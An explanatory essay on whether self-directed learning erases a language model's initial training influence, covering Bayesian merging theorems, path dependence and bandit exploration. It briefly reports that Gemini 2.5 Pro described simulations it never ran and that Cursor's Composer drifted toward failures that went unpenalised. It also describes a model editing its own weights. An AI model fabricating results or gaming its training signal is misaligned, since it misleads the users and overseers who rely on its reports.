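# Does self-directed learning erase the influence of a learner's initial training data?

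## The question and how to measure an answer

Most of what an AI system can do comes from data that people chose for it. Some systems then keep learning with less supervision by choosing what to read, writing and grading their own practice material, or reasoning about an answer and revising it. Self-directed learning here means any of these activities, and initial data means everything that went into the system before they began. The question is whether enough self-directed learning can erase the influence of the initial data.

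Suppose two copies of one language model, A and B, are trained on different accounts of why an ancient port fell out of use. In A's documents the harbour silted up, and in B's raiders burned the port. Both copies then get the same library of excavation reports, tax rolls and sediment cores, the same amount of time, and no teacher. If they end up with different beliefs about the port, the outcome is path dependent, meaning that the final beliefs depend on the content or order of earlier training even though the later opportunities to learn were the same. Belief here means what a system states, with what probability, and how it acts on it, so the term doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

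### The belief gap

Ask each copy how probable it is that silt killed the port. If A answers 0.9 and B answers 0.2, the belief gap on that claim is 0.7. For a bank of questions, average the gaps:

G(t) = average over questions q of |p_A(q, t) − p_B(q, t)|

where t is the amount of self-directed study so far and p_A and p_B are the two copies' probabilities. The gap vanishes if G(t) goes to zero as t grows. It shrinks if it settles somewhere below its starting value, persists if it stays about where it began, and grows if study drives the copies further apart. Convergence is the shrinking, whether or not it goes all the way.

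Under certain conditions, one can prove with Bayesian theory that shared evidence eventually closes the gap between learners with different initial training data. An experiment can't establish this, because it measures the gap only after a finite amount of study. If the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the result is equally consistent with a gap that is heading to zero and one that will stay at 0.1.

The choice of scale affects how large a disagreement appears. If A rates a claim at one in a hundred and B at one in a million, their probabilities differ by only about 0.01, which looks like agreement, but A's odds are about ten thousand times B's. For rare events with high stakes, the difference in log-odds is probably the better measure.

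The choice of questions also affects the measurement. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small open models on invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Models trained repeatedly on one sentence could often state the fact but still fail a question that required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the grader accepted a statement of the fact than when it required the right conclusion. With 24 varied examples per fact, the difference dropped to 3 or 4 points. Twins could therefore disagree when stating facts but hardly at all when reasoning from them, and a questionnaire that tests only recall would overstate how deep their disagreement goes.

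### Agreement, truth, traces and chance

Two copies can agree and both be wrong. If the library holds a forged chronicle of the raid and little else, A and B may both settle on the raiders, and the gap will vanish without either copy having learned what happened to the port. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the copies are right, although two copies that are both right must agree, because the gap on any claim is at most A's error plus B's error.

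Models that behave alike can also differ in their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model one after another, then tested the earlier ones. In 54 cases the final model failed every question about a fact that it had once trained on as a repeated statement. But a plain statement of the lost fact had kept a median of 69% of the rise in log-probability that the original training produced. They scored only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. The result is still a reason to use "forgetting" only for a loss of measured performance. Twins might give the same answers about the port while their weights keep different traces of their training, which an unusual prompt or further training might bring out.

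Chance can also make learners differ. Training and text generation both use random numbers determined by a number called the seed, so two copies with identical initial data but different seeds will usually end up different. The control is a double of A, trained on the same documents with a different seed. If A and its double end 0.15 apart while A and B end 0.2 apart, the different accounts of the port explain little of the gap. The double has to go through the whole period of study, because one random early choice of book can change what a learner reads later.

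### How a language model learns

A language model is a network of artificial neurons, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one neuron's activity affects another's. The weights start out random, as the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. The standard method is gradient descent. A loss function scores how wrong the model's output is, calculus gives the direction in which a change to each weight would raise that loss, and the training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

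new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Each step depends on the current data and the current weights, which were shaped by earlier steps. This makes path dependence possible but doesn't show how strong it is.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, developers train the model in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and normally release one with its weights fixed.

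A released model can still take in new text through its context window, which is the text it can draw on at once. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. Facts placed in the window can change an answer immediately without changing the model's weights.

The port documents could be added at any of these points. Twin models made by fine-tuning share all their pretraining data and differ by one shelf of documents, so they are easy to compare but are a mild test. Models with different pretraining would differ on far more than the port.

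### Self-directed learning in late 2026

The most familiar kind of self-directed learning happens within a context. A model searches, reads, reasons and changes its answer, and some products save notes for the next session. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes this from continual learning proper because retrieval and remembered chats supply information in context without changing the weights. If the context and the notes are deleted, copy A goes back to silt. Later learning of this kind can also overwrite earlier learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one 8-billion-parameter model, including *GEPA*, which repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt based on its mistakes. *GEPA* raised accuracy on finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain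 disappeared once the method moved on to biology.

In a second kind, developers train the model in a loop on what it does in use. The most extensive public example comes from the coding company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the company's Composer model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then tests the updated model for regressions and releases it if it passes. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%.

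Composer's training is only partly self-directed, since Composer does not choose its curriculum but its behaviour does shape its data. The developers at first discarded any example containing an invalid tool call (a malformed command to another program). Training then pushed Composer toward making invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because those failures were never penalised. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Without such supervisors, a learner would have kept training on data that omitted its own failures.

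The third kind, continual weight updates, would let the weights change throughout deployment with no separate release. The twin question matters most here, because study would alter the same weights that the initial data shaped. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. That has not clearly happened. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) still opens by describing language models as trained once and frozen.

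Fan and colleagues' experiment is the most literal case of self-directed weight change so far. They gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. They blocked all gradient-based training, so the model wrote code to alter its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves. The result is striking but narrow. The task targeted answers that failed by running out of tokens, one of which had repeated a single sentence 549 times. Each session also began again from the original weights, and in five of the first eight the model withdrew without making an edit. The experiment shows that a model can repair a fault in its own weights, but it did not test whether months of self-directed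 study can change a model's views on a subject such as history.

Models still have the most trouble accumulating new facts without losing earlier ones. After twenty facts in a row, the model that O'Neill and colleagues trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when it was trained on varied examples. Some of that difference may come from smaller changes to the weights, which the experiment did not control for. Models can also fail to replace outdated beliefs, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls "catastrophic memorizing". That paper also tested models on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Methods that train a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs accumulated knowledge steadily but struggled to replace old facts. Online reinforcement learning replaced them better but was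 sensitive to noisy rewards. Whether the influence of initial data fades can therefore depend on the update method as well as on the quality of the new evidence.

Several groups are trying to control where new learning goes:

- Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a model on seven tasks in turn. When updates went only into a separate memory table, the drift in the model's internal representations levelled off after the first task. It kept accumulating when they went into low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights.
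- *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) has the model learn to select which of its weights should store each new text, with a penalty for disturbing earlier material.
- *Learning, Fast and Slow* puts task-specific lessons into an optimised context so that the weights need to move less.

Practitioners sound cautious about long runs. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three of them, including Charlie O'Neill of the fact-writing study. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill said that supervised fine-tuning and one common form of distillation lead to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, while reinforcement learning preserves more but adds less new knowledge. Beren Millidge, another guest, said that the gains from endlessly training one base model level off, which is why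 developers eventually train a new one. In practice, then, a developer may replace all the initial data before self-directed learning has had much time to change its influence.

### Path dependence within a training run

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, asked how much a trained model's behaviour depends on the details of the training process. Their definition includes accidents such as the random seed and the order in which a network learns its features, as well as deliberate changes. The twins differ in content by design, so they test one part of this broader question.

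The post breaks path dependence into eight strands, four of which are most relevant to the twins. Variance across runs is the difference that seeds alone produce. Stability of clusters applies when models fall into a few distinct types. For example, models might encode the colour of apples only in two particular neurons or in one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). If such clusters are stable, training returns a model to its old type after a weak push, but a strong push moves it to the other type permanently. Survival of circuits is whether groups of neurons that learned a function early still perform it at the end. Sensitivity to early interventions is how much a small amount of special training early on changes the final model.

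The remaining strands cover small changes in the training setup, whether distinct clusters exist at all, how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether a simple formula could predict which solution training will find. Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that all eight strands rise and fall together but said they had no proof. In principle, the strands can vary independently. For example, nearly every random start might lead to the same final model while a deliberate early push leads to a different one, so low variance across seeds would not show that A and B must converge.

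Their three reasons for expecting high path dependence concern how training works. First, there may be several stable ways to divide the world into concepts, each good enough that further training doesn't change it. Second, a feature learned early can keep others from developing, because once a crude rule handles most examples, little error is left to drive the learning of a better rule. Third, some abilities need many steps in sequence, with parts that are useless alone, so whether a model ever acquires them may depend on what it learned before.

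The influence of the initial data could also disappear. A network may wipe out its early circuits through something like grokking, a sudden late change from memorised answers to a general rule. The data may determine the right way to represent a problem so strongly that every training path leads to it. Many easy paths may also connect solutions that look very different, which would keep training from getting stuck. The post adds a case that an experiment stopped too early could miss, in which two runs develop different features and appear settled before a late component destroys both sets of features.

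Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about which picture is right and called for experiments. One reader replied that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others not, so there may be no single answer for all of machine learning, and another reader agreed. That seems right, especially for self-directed learning. In an ordinary training run, the developers fix the data in advance. When the learner's own behaviour helps determine what it trains on next, as with Composer's broken tool calls, an early difference between A and B can change the data each trains on later.

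## When shared evidence outweighs different starting beliefs

The best reason to expect A and B to end up agreeing comes from Bayesian probability theory, which describes how an ideal learner would revise its beliefs. The learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees a given body of evidence. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities it should hold afterwards. The rule is easiest to follow in odds. For a hypothesis H and observations x₁ to xₙ that are independent of one another both when H is true and when it is false,

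log [P(H | x₁…xₙ) / P(not H | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(H) / P(not H)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | H) / P(xᵢ | not H)]

The first term on the right is the prior, and it stays constant. Each observation adds a term to the sum. That term is positive if the observation was more probable under H than under the alternative, negative if less probable, and zero if equally probable. If H is true and the observations are informative, these terms are positive on average, so the sum grows roughly in proportion to n.

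In the port example, A's 0.9 for silt is odds of 9 to 1 and B's 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose each sediment core is twice as probable if the harbour silted up as if raiders burned the port. Ten independent cores multiply both learners' odds by 1,024, to 9,216 to 1 for A and 256 to 1 for B. The gap in probability falls from 0.7 to less than 0.004, but A's odds are still 36 times B's, as they were at the start. When two learners read the evidence in the same way, the difference in their log-odds stays the same, but enough evidence for one explanation moves both probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly differ.

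### Estimating a coin's bias

Convergence is slower when the learners have to estimate a quantity. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard calculation for a coin. The prior is a Beta(α, β) distribution, which acts as if the learner had already seen α heads and β tails. After n flips with k heads, the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), and its mean is (α + k)/(α + β + n).

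Give two learners priors worth 100 flips each, one with mean 0.9 (90 heads and 10 tails) and one with mean 0.1 (the reverse). They watch the same flips of a fair coin:

| Flips seen | First estimate | Second estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 9,900 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.008 |

The estimates assume that exactly half the flips are heads, but the gap between them after n flips is 80/(100 + n) however the coin lands, because the number of heads cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Once n is large, cutting the gap to a tenth takes about ten times as many flips.

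### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of agreement is far more general than coins. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners assign to everything they might ever observe, and let Pₜ and Qₜ be their probabilities about the future once both have seen the same first t observations. In the form given by *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the theorem is:

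if Q(D) = 0 implies P(D) = 0 for every event D, then sup over D of |Pₜ(D) − Qₜ(D)| → 0 as t → ∞, with P-probability 1

The condition, absolute continuity, means that the second learner gives some probability, however small, to everything that the first gives some probability. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two learners' probabilities for any future event, then shrinks to zero. This is a stricter measure than the average gap G(t), and it covers events that no finite record could settle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this result to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a learner's prior gives some weight to the process that generates the ravens, its probability for the hypothesis will converge to the probability under that process.

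In principle, the theorem could cover a library of mixed documents, because the observations don't have to resemble repeated coin flips. But both learners have to read the same documents, and learners that choose their own reading may not.

The probability of 1 in the theorem is the one the first learner assigns. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the Bayesian interpretation, the first forecaster believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. If each learner allows for whatever the other allows, both expect agreement, but their expectation does not guarantee it. The paper also proves a betting version of the theorem, in which a sceptic has a strategy that discredits at least one forecaster, by betting successfully against their forecasts, unless the two sets of forecasts converge.

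*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also close to necessary for beliefs to merge. This is a demanding condition for two learners that weren't designed to meet it. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, which studies how typical it is for beliefs never to merge, concludes that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on learners' initial beliefs.

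### Doob's consistency theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about forecasts of what the learners will observe. For agreement about a hidden cause, such as what ended the port, the classic result is Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949, which Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, proves in full. Let θ be the unknown quantity, Π the prior over its possible values, and P_θ the distribution of a single observation when θ is the true value. The observations are independent draws from P_θ. Apart from a technical condition on measurability, the theorem requires only that the data can tell the hypotheses apart:

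θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

There is then a set of values with prior probability 1 such that, if the true value θ₀ belongs to it, for every neighbourhood B of θ₀,

Π(B | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞, with P_θ₀-probability 1

The posterior concentrates around the true value, θ₀. If θ₀ belongs to both learners' sets, they both converge to it and so end up agreeing, even if they see different flips of the same coin.

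The proof first shows that an ideal Bayesian's estimates converge. Its current estimate equals the expected value of its later estimates, because it would already have made any change it could predict. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and martingales converge under mild conditions. The second step identifies the limit, which is the estimate the learner would make with infinite data. That estimate equals θ, because long-run frequencies determine P_θ and only one value of θ fits it.

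The theorem's weak point is the phrase "prior probability 1". A learner who starts out certain that a coin's bias is one third satisfies the theorem, but the set of values for which it guarantees convergence then contains only one third. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions negligible. If θ has finitely many dimensions and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have total volume zero. He concedes that the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular value is an exception. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) recounts David Freedman's 1963 proof that, for a process with finitely many outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of it.

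Unlike flips of a coin, the documents in a library don't all come from one distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example where observations are independent but come from different distributions, and a theorem of Doob's type fails.

### How agreement fails

A prior of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with two heads, picks one and tosses three heads in a row. A learner who thought each coin equally likely raises the probability of the two-headed coin from one third to 0.8. A learner who had ruled that coin out stays at zero, and the gap between them widens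 towards 1 with every further head. Evidence can overcome a tiny prior much more easily than a zero. If each observation favours a hypothesis by two to one, 40 independent observations raise its probability from one in a trillion to about even odds.

Evidence also can't settle a question if the competing answers predict the same data. In Belot's example, learners watch tosses of a coin and must work out whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses settle the bias but leave every learner's opinion about the denomination unchanged. Likewise, the sediment might look the same whether the harbour silted up first or silted up from neglect after raiders burned the port. If so, more cores would not bring A and B any closer to agreement.

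Doubt about a source can have the same effect. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that the usual results assume learners know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. Even a vanishingly small uncertainty about those probabilities can leave them in substantial, permanent disagreement.

For example, suppose two learners consider raid and silt equally likely, and both are 99% sure that an archive's chronicles are right 90% of the time. The first learner gives a 0.9% probability to the chronicles being right 70% of the time and 0.1% to their being right 30% of the time. The second swaps those two probabilities. In the long run, 70% of the chronicles blame raiders. If the chronicles were 90% accurate, that share would be 90% or 10%, so both learners rule out 90% accuracy. Either raiders came and the chronicles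 are 70% accurate, or they didn't and the chronicles are 30% accurate. The first learner now gives the raid a probability of 90%, and the second gives it 10%.

The two began with identical beliefs about the port and ended 0.8 apart after reading the same archive. They still agree exactly about what the next chronicle will probably contain, so their forecasts have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires. Each had been 99% sure that the archive would not turn out like this. Slight doubts don't always cause so much disagreement, and *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2008), an earlier draft, also described the conditions under which they cause only a little. For language models this may be the most important failure, since a model learns from its initial data which sources to trust as well as what happened.

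Learners can also fail to consider the true hypothesis, a case that Robert Berk analysed in 1966. Suppose a coin is fair, but one learner considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.7. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the evidence favours 0.4 over 0.7 by about 800 to 1, and with more flips the learner becomes certain of 0.4, the option closer to the truth. A second learner who sees the same flips but considers only 0.3 and 0.6 becomes certain of 0.6. If both had started with the first learner's options, they would have agreed on 0.4, which is still wrong.

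When a problem has infinitely many dimensions, positive prior weight around the truth is no longer enough to ensure that a learner finds it. An example is a process that can produce any whole number, each with its own unknown chance. As Belot reports, Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses, a learner can start with a prior that gives weight around the true one and still become ever more certain of the other as data from the true one arrive. In a topological sense of "typical", a typical prior spreads its weight over every region and still fails to converge on the truth when the true hypothesis is typical. Some special priors do succeed. According to Belot, statisticians' rule of thumb is that spreading the prior everywhere is enough in finitely many dimensions but not in infinitely many. The possible contents of a library look more like the infinite case than the case of a coin.

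### Belot's objection

Belot uses such failures to argue that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones one digit at a time and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would bring its probability for "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

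Belot then builds a sequence that defeats any such prior. The learner sees digits from a periodic sequence until it leans towards "periodic", then digits from a non-periodic sequence until it leans the other way, and this repeats forever, so it never stops changing its mind. For an open-minded prior, these defeating sequences are typical in the topological sense, yet the prior gives the whole set of them probability zero. The learner therefore can't coherently assign any positive chance to being fooled in the long run. Belot accepts that methods other than Bayes' rule face the same defeats, but he objects that a Bayesian learner must be certain of success.

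He also considers two responses. One is to dismiss the defeating sequences as sceptical fantasies, but in this problem observation eventually refutes every false sequence. The other is to ban open-minded priors. He finds that strange too, because someone studying a possibly chaotic physical system may reasonably think that no finite record could settle for good whether its behaviour is periodic.

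Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. The convergence theorems rely on this rule, and a Bayesian who rejects it may give failure to converge a positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend Elga's reply, but they point out that Belot needs humility only to be permissible, not compulsory.

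No learner can hold non-extreme views about every event in an uncountable space, so *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski and colleagues, proposes a different standard of modesty. It requires rival learners to agree on which events have probability zero. With countable additivity, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then applies again, in both directions. This reply is more useful for A and B because the question is whether they will agree. But it assumes they already agree on which events have probability zero, and different initial data might have removed that agreement.

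### Do language models update like this?

The theorems apply to a language model only as far as it updates like a Bayesian, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gupta and colleagues tested small open models on coin flips described in the prompt. With no example flips, all the models gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating a bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Example flips changed their predictions much more. Three examples brought the predictions a good deal closer to the right distribution, but a hundred did not bring them all the way there.

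The models also discounted old flips. Gupta and colleagues showed them 50 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, then 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. The models' estimates were best fit by a Bayesian update that multiplied the weight of everything earlier by a factor γ at each flip. γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across the models, while an ideal learner with an unchanging coin would use 1. If the two coin learners in the table used 0.91, their gap after 100 flips would be less than 0.001 instead of 0.40. They would lose their initial beliefs quickly, but they would lose evidence just as fast, so their estimates would always follow the last dozen or so flips. Discounting helps when the coin changes, as it did halfway through this test, so models may discount less when the coin stays the same.

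The size of the updates is often wrong too. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions often moved towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian answer was still moderate. This seems to conflict with *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which found that larger and more capable pretrained models update more coherently. But the two tests differ, and a model could become more coherent in general while still overreacting to lopsided coins. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also reports a 2024 experiment in which language models violated the martingale property, on which Doob's proof depends. The Martingale Score, a measure of entrenchment, is based on the same property.

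Most of those tests read a probability directly from the model without letting it reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that reasoning can make a model's updates much more accurate. In one of their tasks, a model had to identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belonged to, using up to six experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and the exact probability distributions. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, recent models computed nearly exact posteriors. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal learner once it could execute code.

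So current systems can do the arithmetic, but the twins need to do more, because nobody will give A and B an agreed prior or tell them how probable each tax roll is under each account of the port. Filbry and colleagues also found that models often gave incoherent probabilities when asked related questions in separate conversations. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, the model broke the rule in over half the test cases. When the questions were in the same conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma, an open model. A belief gap measured in separate chats could therefore include a fair amount of noise.

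Training affects how a model updates its beliefs as well as which beliefs it starts with. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommended flights to a simulated traveller with hidden preferences. Over five rounds, each model saw which of three flights the traveller preferred. A model fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including the wrong ones, later agreed with that Bayesian 84% of the time. A model fine-tuned on the traveller's true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model agreed at a rate near chance. If A's and B's initial data had taught them to weigh evidence differently, the same library could change their beliefs by different amounts.

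### No deadline for agreement

Even for ideal learners, neither theorem gives a number of flips that is enough to bring every pair of priors close to agreement. Suppose the two coin learners' priors are worth m flips each instead of 100. The gap after n flips is then 0.8m/(m + n), which falls to 0.08 after 9m flips. That is 900 flips when m is 100 and nine million when m is a million, and both pairs of priors meet the conditions of both theorems. For any number of flips, some pair of learners will still be almost 0.8 apart after seeing them all.

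A bound exists only for a restricted set of priors. For example, if no prior is worth more than 100 flips, 900 flips will always bring these two learners within 0.08 of each other. An observer could work out m, the number of flips a prior is worth, from an ideal learner's response to a single flip. One tail lowers an estimate of 0.9 by about 0.009 if the prior is worth 100 flips, and by less than a millionth if it is worth a million. An observer would learn much less from the same measurement of a language model that overreacts or discounts old evidence, because such a model has no fixed m.

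## When the learner chooses what to study

The merging theorem compares two learners that have read the same documents. Learners that direct their own study usually won't meet that condition, because a learner's beliefs determine what it looks at, and what it finds there determines its later beliefs. If copies A and B have the same library, but A's initial data left it with a low opinion of monastery chronicles, A may never open one, and then it can't find out whether its opinion was fair. B thinks better of them and reads dozens, so the two copies no longer have the same evidence.

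### Two archives

Suppose a request to the tax archive finds a useful document half the time, and both copies know this. Neither has tried the harbour archive, where the true rate is 70%. A's initial data gave it a Beta(2, 3) prior for the harbour archive's rate, with a mean of 0.4, and B's gave it a Beta(3, 2) prior, with a mean of 0.6. Each copy sends every request to the archive it currently rates higher, and picks the harbour archive if they tie.

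A never tries the harbour archive, so after a million requests its estimate is still 0.4. Nothing it has seen suggests a mistake, because the tax archive keeps delivering at the expected rate.

B does try the harbour archive. One miss there lowers B's estimate to 3/6, a tie, and a second lowers it to 3/7. B then returns to the tax archive permanently, because requests there give no information about the harbour archive. The chance that the first two requests both miss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. B can also leave later, because its estimate falls below one half whenever misses outnumber hits by two. By a standard result about random walks, the probability that this ever happens is (0.3/0.7)², or about 0.18.

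| What B does | Probability | A's final estimate | B's final estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with the harbour archive | 0.82 | 0.4 | approaches 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Leaves after two misses | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Leaves later | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.44 to just under 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.1 |

The gap between the copies was 0.2 at the start, and their study will most likely widen it. When B leaves early, they nearly agree, but only because both are wrong. If both copies had instead received the same n results from the harbour archive, the gap would have been 1/(5 + n), which is 0.01 after 95 results.

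Luck also matters more here than it does for learners that share their evidence. If two copies of B start with the same prior but have different luck, there is about a 30% chance that one will settle in the harbour archive and the other will leave it for good.

### When it is rational to stop learning

A's rule is short-sighted. A's prior gives a 31% chance that the harbour archive is the better one, and a learner that planned ahead would take that into account. A could make one request there, make a second if the first hits, and switch if both hit. The first request yields on average 0.1 fewer useful documents than a request to the tax archive. The second loses nothing, because A's estimate for the harbour archive is then 0.5, the same as for the tax archive. A gives both requests a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of hitting, which would raise its estimate to 4/7, or 1/14 above the tax archive. The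 plan therefore gains an average of 0.2/14, or 1/70, of a useful document for each later request, and the total gain exceeds the initial loss if A has more than seven requests left after these two.

Planning ahead doesn't always help the learner, though. Suppose A values each request half as much as the one before. Even if A learned the harbour archive's true rate from its first request there, the knowledge would be worth only about 0.044, less than the 0.1 that A would lose by making the request, so the best plan given A's prior is never to look there.

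Economists proved general versions of this in the 1970s and 1980s. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who experiments with prices and discounts future profits. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) recounts his result that even the optimal policy has some chance of never identifying the best option, which Rothschild called incomplete learning. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to a broad class of problems in which a decision-maker can give up immediate reward for information. Under general conditions, the decision-maker's beliefs settle down, but not necessarily on the truth. So the twins may still disagree after each one's beliefs have stopped changing.

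Keskin and Zeevi analysed a learner that always acts as if its current best estimate were certain. They proved that its estimates can converge to a wrong value, at which its actions produce no further information. For example, a doctor who keeps lowering the dose of a drug as its estimated effect falls will eventually prescribe so little that patients' responses reveal almost nothing about what the drug does.

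*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the corresponding idea for games. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. A is in this position with its two archives, since it is right about the one it uses.

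The usual repair is forced exploration, in which the learner sometimes departs from what looks best. An ε-greedy learner makes a random choice with probability ε. With ε at 0.1, A would send one request in 20 to the harbour archive, and its estimate would eventually approach 0.7. The price is that it would go on choosing at random after it had learned the answer. One request in 20 would then go to the worse archive, at a cost of 0.2 each time. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods waste less. A common version scores each option as

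average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all choices so far and n counts the choices of that option. If the learner neglects an option, t grows while n stays put, so the score rises until the learner tries the option again.

Keskin and Zeevi found that limiting how much of its past data the learner uses also prevents incomplete learning in a fairly general class of problems, without any forced exploration. Discounting old evidence made language models poor at estimating a coin with a fixed bias, but it might therefore help some learners escape a wrong belief. It would not help A, which has no observations of the harbour archive to discount.

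### The dogmatic prior

A's prior was only mildly pessimistic, and a fairly short list of future requests was enough to justify a look. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a prior can also stop a far-sighted learner from exploring. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, so the prior depends on which reference computer the programs are written for.

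For a learner that only predicts, the choice hardly matters. If it is predicting a sequence that some program generates, changing the reference computer changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. Take any computable policy π, a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history, and an ordinary universal prior ξ. Scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing forever after the first departure from π. The new prior is

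ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Leaving π can earn reward only if ν is false, so the expected value of leaving is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that leaving π means permanent ruin, and it follows π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01.

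Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Under it, AIXI can forever predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. It can also stay with any option that has a non-zero expected payout, however much better the others are. The prior doesn't rule anything out, so it satisfies Cromwell's rule, and the agent's expectations about its own policy converge to the truth. But the agent never learns about the actions it doesn't take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later proved a more general version, which pairs each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from π and gives the copy much more weight.

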